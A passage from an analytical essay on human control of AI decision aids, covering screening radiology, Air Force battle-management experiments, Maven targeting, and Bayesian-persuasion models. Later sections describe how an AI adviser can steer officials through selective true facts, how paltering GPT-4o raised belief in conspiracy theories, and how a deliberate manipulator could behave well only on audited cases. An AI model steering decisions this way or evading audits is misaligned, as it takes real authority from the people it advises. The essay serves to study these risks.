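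The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those where the AI made no confident prediction. At that rate, eleven alerts take about 18 minutes to examine, 13 minutes more than eleven ordinary readings. All 2,233 alerts take about 61 hours, or less than one second per woman in the group.

These rough estimates are probably too low, because a few very long readings raise an average but hardly affect a median. They also leave out the consensus conferences and the 337 women who were recalled after an alert but not diagnosed with cancer, about 1.7 for every cancer found. Even if the true reading time were several times longer, the safety net would easily pass the speed test, because screening results are not needed within minutes.

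The figure of 204 may overstate the benefit. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but two readers examined every woman's images, and the other reader might have flagged some of these cancers anyway. Also, 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, so finding it can lead to unnecessary treatment.

### Marking normal images in advance

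PRAIM's other AI function gives a verdict before the radiologist opens the examination. It tagged the examinations of 59% of women in the AI group "normal" in the worklist, and radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on these examinations. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may reduce recalls by exploiting people's tendency to trust automation.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images the software tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57%, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 17% higher than in the control group. This is a strong argument for delegating those readings to the software, and it doesn't depend on the safety net. But leaving those images unread would also have meant missing 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in them.

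In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, while recalls stayed about the same. This main result combines the effects of both AI functions, so it does not show how much of the increase came from the safety net.

The researchers also did not assign examinations to the groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, sometimes after seeing the "normal" tag. Some used the AI software to read examinations tagged "normal" and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better viewing tools. This put more of the easy cases in the AI group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis.

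They corrected for it by giving more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, based on the radiologists involved and the AI's prediction. The results depend heavily on this correction. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Several checks supported the corrected result, including one in which a placebo intervention showed almost no effect. But because radiologists sorted the cases themselves, no adjustment can rule out every difference between the groups. Random assignment would tend to balance such differences.

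### Do people relax when a checker stands behind them?

Having clinicians decide first protects their judgement only if they still make that first decision carefully, and the checker may give them less reason to. Suppose a careful clinician makes errors in 10% of cases and a hurried one in 20%, and that a checker leads either of them to correct half their errors. Without the checker, being careful prevents ten errors per hundred cases, but with it, being careful prevents only five. If the clinician responds by hurrying, the final error rate is 20% × 0.5 = 10%, the same as for a careful clinician working alone.

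More generally, if the checker removes a share c of errors, its benefit disappears once first-attempt errors rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − c).

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative advises organisations to redesign the jobs of people who oversee AI around judgement instead of constant monitoring. A human-first checker does this by giving the monitoring to the machine. The clinician's incentive to be careful can still weaken, because the machine now catches the mistakes.

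AI Consult provides a way to measure this. Korom and colleagues recorded how often the first check in any category was red, before the officer could respond to that alert. This rate should have risen if officers had become less careful, but it fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group over about eleven weeks, while it stayed at 45–50% among officers who never saw the alerts. The researchers conclude that officers learned to avoid common mistakes.

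The evidence is encouraging but has a serious weakness, because the same software both taught the officers and graded them. They may have learned to write notes that it would not flag, or become more careful about the problems it catches and less careful about those it misses. Penda was also coaching and ranking them for much of this time, so the improvement may not have come from the alerts alone.

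The independent physicians compared final decisions, so their estimate of 13% fewer treatment errors already includes any harm from officers relaxing. If officers did relax during those weeks, the harm did not cancel the benefit. Complacency could take longer to develop, though, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on such tools could erode clinicians' skills.

One result from PRAIM is less reassuring, though it concerns the "normal" tags and not the safety net. Among examinations that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the control group. The tags might have made the radiologists less attentive. But they sent almost the same share of these examinations to a consensus conference in both groups (5.2% and 5.1%), which does not suggest that they had stopped looking. The comparison rests on only 45 cancers and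 on groups that the radiologists themselves had sorted, so the difference may be due only to chance or selection.

The best reply to the objection is that having clinicians decide first makes it possible to detect whether they have become less careful. Each case leaves a record of what the clinician decided before the alert, which a system that recommends first does not provide. Every few months, a clinic could have outside physicians grade a sample of these first decisions, including cases where the software raised no alert. If the grades fell, the clinic could switch off the alerts for some visits and see whether its clinicians became more careful again.

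## Battle management experiments: whether a checking aid can keep pace

Breast screening results can wait, so a checker that starts work only after a radiologist has finished does little harm, but in an air battle waiting can do harm. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas to find out how much faster AI tools could make its *battle managers*, the crews who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. It named the series DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming.

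The reasoning behind DASH is a military version of the delegation trap. The side that gets information, decides and gives orders faster can move a full cycle ahead of a slower opponent, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Officials want an AI staff officer that drafts and recommends plans, while human commanders keep the decision to use lethal force.

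DASH therefore tested aids that made recommendations, and no crew had a tool that only checked its plans. But the experiments timed people and machines on similar problems, and those times allow a rough estimate of how a crew with a checker would have done.

### What the crews and the software had to do

A *course of action* is a plan for achieving a commander's aim, including which forces do what, in what order and with what support. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gives an example in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account of the third experiment. A bomber may be able to attack from several directions, and each has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling or surveillance.

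In each experiment, software developers worked alongside battle managers for two weeks and built tools for one step of the planning process. The table uses official figures for the first and third experiments, and figures for the second that Major General Robert Claude gave reporters, published in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
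|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the actions open to the crew | Match a weapon system to a target | Build a whole course of action |
| Software teams | 4 from industry, 1 military | 6 from industry, 1 military | 6 from industry, 1 military |
| Crews | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| People alone | Baseline run | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable |
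| With AI | Crews decided seven times faster | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best system |

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports similar early results from DASH 2. The software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, and two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour.

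Estimates of the speedup vary widely. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain. Breaking Defense also counts the number of options and gets a 400-fold gain. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund puts the gain at sixteen-fold, and one battle manager recalls that the unaided process took about ten minutes.

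All these figures are early ones from the Air Force itself, which has published little about who judged the plans. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) mentions an "assessment team" for DASH 1. For DASH 3, Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account of DASH 3 defines "viable" or mentions hiding from the judges whether a person or a machine wrote each plan. In the first Nairobi study, by contrast, the physicians who graded the notes did not know which officers had the AI tool.

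Experienced crews working on familiar problems would probably do better than the 48% recorded for human planners. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar tasks, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, and people often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure. The company behind the 97% result had reformatted all the data for its software beforehand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

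### Errors that a crew could easily miss

General Claude told reporters that some of the machine plans in DASH 2 were not "completely viable". For example, the software could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky was cloudy. That error is an omission, although The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* uses the word usually applied to things an AI invents. Battle managers also told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

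The Air Force reported that the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

In DASH 3, Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The result is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one about clouds.

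The published results are of little use for the control test because they compare speed, quantity and validity but don't include how often crews approved an invalid plan. In DASH 2, the software ranked the available weapons and often gave its reasons, which made battle managers more confident, according to DefenseScoop. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, verdicts shown with reasons were among the displays that caused clear over-reliance.

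### Computing the consequences of a human plan

The software in DASH 1 had to find actions that were "possible, permissible, and desirable". A restricted aid could help with the first two by calculating whether a tanker can reach an aircraft in time, or by checking a planned strike against the rules of engagement. The crew would judge which actions were desirable.

Suppose an officer in the strait dispute wants an aircraft to patrol above a convoy for four hours (the numbers are invented). The convoy is 300 nautical miles from base and the aircraft flies at 300 knots, so it needs an hour each way and six hours in total. At two tonnes of fuel an hour, the flight uses 12 tonnes. The aircraft carries 13 but must land with at least two in reserve, so the plan is one tonne short. The route also passes two missile batteries, with a 2% and a 3% chance of losing the aircraft. If those risks are independent,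 the total risk is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9%.

The aid reports the missing tonne and the 4.9%. The officer can shorten the patrol by half an hour, find a tanker or drop the idea, and the aid does not recommend any of these options. If it could also block the flight automatically, it would have a veto, a much greater power.

The tools in DASH 3 accounted for risk, fuel, time and routes when they generated plans. Developers could probably adapt those calculations to test plans that people write.

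However, calculation can assess only part of what makes a plan good. A planning manual from the Sri Lanka Navy gives five tests for a course of action: it must be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable from the alternatives, and complete. The Air Force has not said that DASH used these tests. Software could check feasibility and much of completeness, but whether a plan serves the commander's purpose without losing too many lives is mostly a matter of judgement.

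The aid also needs the right data. A checker without weather information would pass the planning software's proposal to use the infrared weapon on a cloudy day. An officer who knew about the clouds could still reject the plan, but might be less likely to think of them after reading that the plan had passed.

A verification-only aid also can't bring up an option nobody has proposed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something he automatically thought of a reconnaissance plane, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. A restricted aid could fill this gap by listing every sensor that covers the area, in alphabetical order.

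### Three drafts and a perfect checker

Suppose three planners each draft an option independently, and each draft has a 48% chance of being viable, as in DASH 3. If they can't tell good drafts from bad ones and pick one at random, they have a usable plan 48% of the time. A perfect checker finds a viable draft whenever there is one, so the chance rises to

1 − 0.52³ ≈ 86%.

This is a large improvement, and it leaves the planning to people. But the three planners still need about 19 minutes to write their drafts, so even an instant check would leave the total near 20 minutes. One planner writing all three drafts in turn could take close to an hour.

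The drafts are unlikely to be fully independent, since planners who misunderstand the same briefing will make the same mistake. Suppose 80% of a crew's drafts are viable on the half of its problems that it understands well, and 16% are viable on the other half. The average is still 48%. With three drafts per problem and a perfect checker, the crew has a usable plan for 99% of the problems it understands well and 41% of the others, or 70% overall.

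Real checkers also make mistakes. If the drafts are independent but the checker passes 10% of bad plans and rejects 10% of good ones, a crew that picks any draft that passes will have a usable plan about 77% of the time.

The crew can do better if the checker shows what is wrong. Suppose a revision takes four minutes and fixes half of the plans that fail. A single draft then has a 74% chance of being viable after one revision and an 87% chance after two, which brings the total time to about 27 minutes. But crews may learn to revise a plan until it passes, which removes only the faults the checker tests for.

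### How much faster a checker can make people

Suppose a task takes time T without help, and people still do a fraction f of the original work at their original speed. Even if the machine does everything else instantly, the task takes at least f × T. The speed-up therefore can't exceed

T / (f × T) = 1 / f.

Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law. If people spend 80% of a 20-minute task drafting and a machine takes over the other 20%, the task still takes at least 16 minutes, a speed-up of no more than 1/0.8 = 1.25. Reading the machine's output adds to that time. For a 19-minute task to be finished in one minute, people could do no more than 1/19 of the original work, or about 5%.

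The same limit applies to recommending aids as long as people take part. In DASH 1, crews with AI tools decided about seven times faster than crews without them, while the software alone in DASH 2 was 120 times faster than people. A follow-up in May 2026 linked several tools. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. The experiments used different tasks, but their results suggest that a restricted aid has to compete with a team that works five to seven times faster than unaided people, rather than with software that answers in eight seconds.

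Writing a course of action is also just one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, according to Breaking Defense. If all the steps took equally long, which is unlikely, making this one instantaneous would speed up the whole process by only about 8%. The aircraft must then fly to the target, so if planning takes 20 minutes and the flight an hour, cutting the planning to one minute reduces the total from 80 minutes to 61. But the time saved grows as developers automate more steps, and the May 2026 experiment covered three types of decision in sequence.

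### Three hundred options for every problem

People could instead let the machine write the plans and do the checking themselves, but they would struggle to keep up. In DASH 2, one vendor generated 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem. At 30 seconds per solution, a person would need 150 minutes to review the solutions to one problem and 50 hours to review them all.

With 20 problems in an hour, a crew has three minutes for each, which is enough to look at six options. A filter has to pick those six from the 300, so even a crew that compares them carefully and chooses freely has relied on the filter to reject the other 294.

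A checker can't reduce the list enough on its own. If 70% of the options are valid, a perfect checker removes 90 and leaves 210, which would still take 105 minutes to review. Software could pick six of the valid ones at random, which would avoid ranking them. But the chance that those six include at least one from the best tenth is only

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

Commanders could also set conditions in advance, for example that no tanker may fly within range of enemy missiles and that the strike must finish within 40 minutes. The software would then show only plans that meet those conditions. People would do more of the selection themselves, provided that someone has time to choose sensible conditions and the resulting list is short enough.

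*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which applies similar methods to ground combat, describes showing the decision maker evaluations one after another as the search finds better options. People can start working with the evaluations early, but the order of the plans may influence which one they accept. The paper leaves open how best to group the results and how people would use the system.

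In its request for software, as published by BidNet Direct, the Air Force already expected more courses of action than people could analyse by hand. It suggested showing them as a network of linked events and also asked for options in rank order.

Officials want the software to do much of the filtering. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says that a human *in the loop* helps to create the decision. When the human is *on the loop*, the computer makes all the recommendations and does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the human will "just make some final decisions". The second arrangement preserves the human's formal authority, but the machine does most of the work that determines the human's options.

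Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command and control programmes, proposes another safeguard in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He wants to begin with narrow uses of AI, where operators still have a good idea of what the result should look like and can question it. This limits the size of the task, but a narrow aid could still recommend. Starting with narrow uses should make errors easier to notice, but it wouldn't give a crew time to read 300 options.

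The experiments are moving towards more recommendation. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* reports that an officer at a forerunner in 2024 called it "a big deal" that some of the software had made the decision for the human. According to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, developers at a sprint in July 2026 were building tools to "automate target action recommendations". ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that officials designed the framework so that successful tools could move to classified networks for operational use.

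### Maven Smart System displays information and ranks options

The American military already uses Maven Smart System, a software platform from the US company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other data on one map. The United States used it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

Some functions of the Maven Smart System fit an aid that only checks and informs. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a user can select a target and compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can also propose and rank those aircraft and weapons, which makes the system a recommending aid. Once the user has chosen, they can send the order from the same screen.

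When a system ranks weapons for a target that a person has chosen, that person has still decided the most serious question, whom or what to attack. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can also use Maven to list targets and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, Maven can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also reports that the military used Maven to generate targets in Iran, but says that humans selected all of them. The accounts are compatible, since a person can make every final selection from a list that software has ranked. It is much less clear how much the ranking affected those choices. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that exactly how Maven helped with targeting there is uncertain.

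Maven also provides a good argument for aids that only inform. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, said in an interview cited by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If a machine did all the collecting instantly and people did the rest as before, the work could go up to about 33 times faster (1/0.03) without the machine recommending anything. Cukor's split was an offhand estimate, but it suggests that a restricted aid can save a great deal of time where people mostly search for information. It would save much less in an exercise like DASH 3, where everyone received the same documents beforehand and had to combine what was in them.

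The saving can also be used to strike more targets instead of giving each one more thought. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* estimates just under three minutes of consideration per target. These averages assume that people review one target at a time. Teams working in parallel would have longer for each target, and planners may have studied some of the targets well before the war.

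Joseph Votel, a former head of US Central Command, defends the use of AI in choosing targets. He told Task & Purpose that his command had often left information unused because it had too few analysts. People deciding without AI could therefore lack relevant facts. In remarks Klare quotes, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worries that human approval of targets could become a formality.

On the first day of the war, a US missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that it is unclear whether AI played a role, and that officials considered human error more likely. According to a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. A checker that relied on those maps would have confirmed the target. It would have needed a separate source, such as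 recent images of the site, to catch the error.

### When a better decision is worth the delay

A slower plan can be the better choice if it is more likely to work. Suppose a crew with a perfect checker has a usable plan 86% of the time after 20 minutes, while a recommending aid gives a usable plan 70% of the time after one minute. If a failed plan costs nothing, the slower crew does better only if the opportunity is still there after the extra 19 minutes in at least

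0.70 / 0.86 ≈ 81%

of cases. That may be true of a bridge, but probably not of a mobile missile launcher. Compared with the best system in DASH 3, at 97%, the slower crew loses even if nothing changes while it works.

Failed plans do have costs, though. They can lose aircraft or kill civilians. Let L be the harm from a failed plan, measured against the benefit of a successful one. The recommending aid is then worth 0.70 − 0.30L on average. The crew with the perfect checker is still worth 0.86 if the opportunity remains, since it knows when it has no viable plan and can hold back. With L = 1, it comes out ahead if the opportunity survives the delay in only 47% of cases. It even beats the 97% system if nothing is lost by waiting and L is greater than about 3.7:

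0.97 − 0.03L < 0.86.

A checker works on machine plans too, which is a problem for this argument. With three independent machine drafts, each 70% likely to be viable, a perfect checker would find at least one viable plan in about 97% of cases (1 − 0.3³), and within seconds. The improvement in quality comes from the checking, so it is no reason to prohibit recommendations. The reason to have people write the drafts is to keep control, especially when a commander's aims are hard to program.

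Better decisions also can't make up for a large difference in the number of plans produced. If p is the share of plans that are usable, improving them can multiply the number of usable plans by at most 1/p, which is about 2.1 for the human planners in DASH 3. At 20 minutes per problem, a crew with a checker can handle three problems an hour and produce about 2.6 usable plans. If 20 problems arrive in that hour, a machine that is right 70% of the time will produce 14 usable plans.

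Quantity matters less when a few decisions outweigh all the others. A cabinet that has to answer one move every twelve hours can easily spend 20 minutes, or several hours, on a better plan. It has far more time than pilots responding to a collision warning or a crew with 20 targets.

An armed force could also add people. Seven crews working in parallel could handle 20 problems an hour, although each problem would still take 20 minutes. But the incentive is to use fewer people. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000.

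## How an adviser that only states true facts can still determine the decision

In the convoy example, the aid left the choice to the officer. But someone had decided that it would compute fuel and losses and not, say, how the neighbour might react to the patrol. Even if an aid states only true facts and recommends nothing, the choice of what it reports can determine the decision. Economists have a simple model of how much this choice can influence a person who makes no mistakes in deciding.

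### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who only wants to be right. Both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Without evidence, she would acquit everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

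The prosecutor must report everything his investigation finds, but he decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. Suppose his investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and a share q of the innocent ones. The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so the largest share he can use is q = 3/7. For 100 defendants, the results are:

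| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminated, so convicted | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared, so acquitted | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her calculation is correct, because an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. At 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts. If she needed slightly more than 50%, the prosecutor would incriminate slightly fewer innocent people, and the judge would convict just under 60% of defendants.

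The adviser cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted, because the judge's beliefs about guilt after the investigation must average out to the 30% she started with. If she convicts a share x of defendants at a belief of 50% and is certain that the rest are innocent, then 0.5x = 0.3, and x = 0.6. With a higher threshold t, the maximum share is 0.3/t, so a judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants. A demanding standard of evidence therefore limits this kind of influence only when the adviser wants to change the default decision, and it helps an adviser who wants acquittals.

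The investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate. If she acquits everyone, she is right about 70 defendants in 100 and wrongly acquits the other 30. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is still right about 70, but her 30 errors are now wrongful convictions.

The result requires the prosecutor to commit to the design of his investigation before he knows what it will find, and then to report the finding truthfully. If he could hide unhelpful results, the judge would have reason to discount the helpful ones. Software largely meets the first assumption, since its developers usually write the rules for selecting information before a case arises. In the model, the prosecutor can also choose any investigation, so 60% is an upper limit. Real tests may not allow the error rate to be set so precisely.

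The prosecutor must also know what the judge believes at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this requirement and considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. An AI adviser with a record of a cabinet's past decisions would be in a similar position.

Finally, the judge knows how the investigation works, but officials will often not know how an AI system selects its facts. This probably makes them easier to influence than she is.

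### Choosing what to check, compute and show

Suppose the cabinet in the strait dispute thinks a blockade is 30% likely and will send an escort if the probability reaches 50% (all numbers here are invented). The aid has time for one check. It could find out whether supply ships are loading, which happens before every blockade and at no other time, or whether warships have left port, which happens before every blockade but also in 3/7 of the cases when no blockade is coming.

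Both checks give true answers, and neither is a recommendation. But across many such disputes, the cabinet would send an escort 30% of the time after the first check and 60% of the time after the second. A developer who wanted more escorts would only have to make the aid check the port first.

A verification-only aid can have a similar effect by testing one side's claims. Suppose a briefing contains ten claims for an escort and ten against, all equally strong, and two of each ten are false. An aid that tests them all leaves eight on each side. An aid that tests only the claims against an escort leaves ten for and eight against. If each claim doubles or halves the odds that an escort is the right response, a cabinet that began at even odds ends at

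2¹⁰ / 2⁸ = 4 to 1,

or 80%, although every correction was accurate. If the cabinet knew which claims the aid had skipped, it could give them less weight.

The consequences an adviser computes also depend on how far ahead it calculates. A protest costs almost nothing in the first month, but over a year the lost trade might make it the most expensive response. In all these cases the cabinet decides on accurate information, but much of the real authority belongs to whoever set the rules for what the adviser reports.

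### Deliberate steering and unintended bias

An aid's selection of facts can be one-sided even when nobody wants a particular outcome. An aid may report mostly on fuel and distance, and little on a foreign leader's pride, because databases contain figures only for the first two. The red marks on damp runways in the diversion study came from a badly chosen threshold. In the house-price study, unintentionally one-sided evidence misled every participant about one house.

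A bias in the aid may do the same harm to a single decision whether or not anyone intended it. But an unintended bias doesn't change when someone looks for it, so ordinary testing can reveal it. Someone who is steering decisions on purpose can make the aid behave well on the cases that auditors are likely to examine.

The prosecutor's method leaves a pattern. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits but only just persuaded of guilt when she convicts. Officials could check their own records for this pattern. If they chose escorts on barely sufficient evidence and rejected them only on conclusive evidence, they would have reason to examine the aid. This wouldn't prove intent, and a careful manipulator could make the pattern less clear by accepting somewhat less influence.

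The control test mainly measures what people do when the aid is wrong. Every statement in these examples is true, so the test needs a small change. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same case with different selections of true facts. If the groups' decisions differed in line with the selections, the choice of facts would be determining the outcome, whether or not anyone intended it.

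### True facts in support of false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came close to running such an experiment. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In one experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

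When an AI was told to argue for a theory using only true facts, people still believed the theory more afterwards, by an average of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment that allowed the AI to lie, the increase was 11.9 points. The instruction to use only true facts reduced the increase partly because the AI did not promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other conversations, belief rose by between seven and eight points (calculated).

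About 6% of the truthful AI's checkable claims were false, so true facts may not account for the whole effect. But belief rose by about five points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. The AI seems to have emphasised suggestive facts and left out context, a tactic called *paltering*. The truth still had an advantage, since the AI lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against the theories.

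Developers can also train a model to resist such instructions. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, to promote the theories, it argued against them in most conversations. This helps when a claim is plainly false, but the question of whether to send an escort has no agreed answer for a model to defend.

### The number of facts

The quantity of information can matter as much as its slant. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Each model followed one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group.

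Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

When told to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive, and false claims had no clear extra effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. An aid that made only true claims could therefore probably persuade about as well, if it could find enough of them.

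Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Three of their experiments covered 16,088 text conversations, mostly about ten British policy proposals. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
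|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI still led by 4.1 points after 43 of the debaters had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against it. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' own pace, about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of 294 words almost at once. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Capping an aid's output would be an easy precaution and would save reading time, but a shorter set of claims can be just as one-sided.

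Whether people felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and canvassers by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading comes too late to protect a cabinet that has to decide the same afternoon.

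These experiments can't show how often an aid would change an official decision. The participants were paid volunteers giving opinions on matters they had no power over. They talked to the AI alone, whereas officials have colleagues, specialist knowledge and responsibility for the result. In the 2026 experiments, AI's advantage in persuasion over humans was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

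But officials might consult the same aid every day, and nobody has measured the effect of that. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which the developers of a restricted aid would presumably not do. A shift of 12.9 points in agreement changes a decision only if the person was already close to changing their mind.

### A checklist that people write

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of questions away from the aid. In the courtroom example, the judge would design the investigation herself. Suppose the best test available incriminates every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in seven. An incriminated defendant is then 75% likely to be guilty. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts 40 and reaches the right verdict in 90 cases, compared with 70 when the prosecutor designs the investigation.

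A cabinet could write a fixed list of questions that the aid must answer for every option. What would it cost after a month and after a year? How many people might die? How could the neighbour respond? Which facts behind these answers are unconfirmed? The aid would have to leave a blank wherever it had no answer, so that officials could see what was missing.

Officials can write the list of questions in quiet weeks, so most of the work is done before a decision has to be made. Asking fifteen questions about each of three options still produces 45 answers, which would take 45 minutes to read at a minute each. That is manageable in twelve hours, but a battle management crew with three minutes per problem could read only three answers.

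A checklist fails when people don't know what to ask. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of a patient who doesn't know which factors matter in choosing between treatments and relies on a doctor who may earn more from one treatment. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post about persuasive AI, an economist doubts that anyone can define all the possible states of the world in most practical cases. A rival who learns what is on the list can also look for a move it doesn't cover.

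The aid could be allowed to add, say, three considerations of its own under a separate heading. This would restore some of its ability to steer the decision, but officials would at least know which points it had chosen. Even with a checklist, the aid would still select the evidence behind each answer.

### Aids with opposed aims

In court, the defence can answer the prosecutor. The cabinet could similarly use two aids, one to find facts in favour of an escort and one to find facts against it.

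In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) study advisers who provide verifiable information to get the decision they want. They find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing advisers, because she can infer that whatever an adviser leaves out would weaken his case. If an adviser who wants an escort doesn't mention the supply ships, for example, they probably haven't moved. But she must know what the adviser could have reported and what he wants. If she doesn't, competition is not generally enough to bring out everything relevant, though it can be if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

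*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows why opposition between advisers can work so well. In its model, each adviser can add to what the others reveal but cannot take anything away. Suppose the defence can also order any investigation it likes. When the prosecutor's evidence leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, even slight evidence of innocence produces an acquittal, so the defence looks for some. The prosecutor then has a reason to look for more evidence of guilt. As long as doubt remains, one side can gain by adding information, so the only stable result is that the judge learns the truth and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

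*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that competition can also reduce what people learn. In its example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given consumer. Half of consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more than 50% likely to be highly effective. Each company can reveal the truth about its own drug or stay silent.

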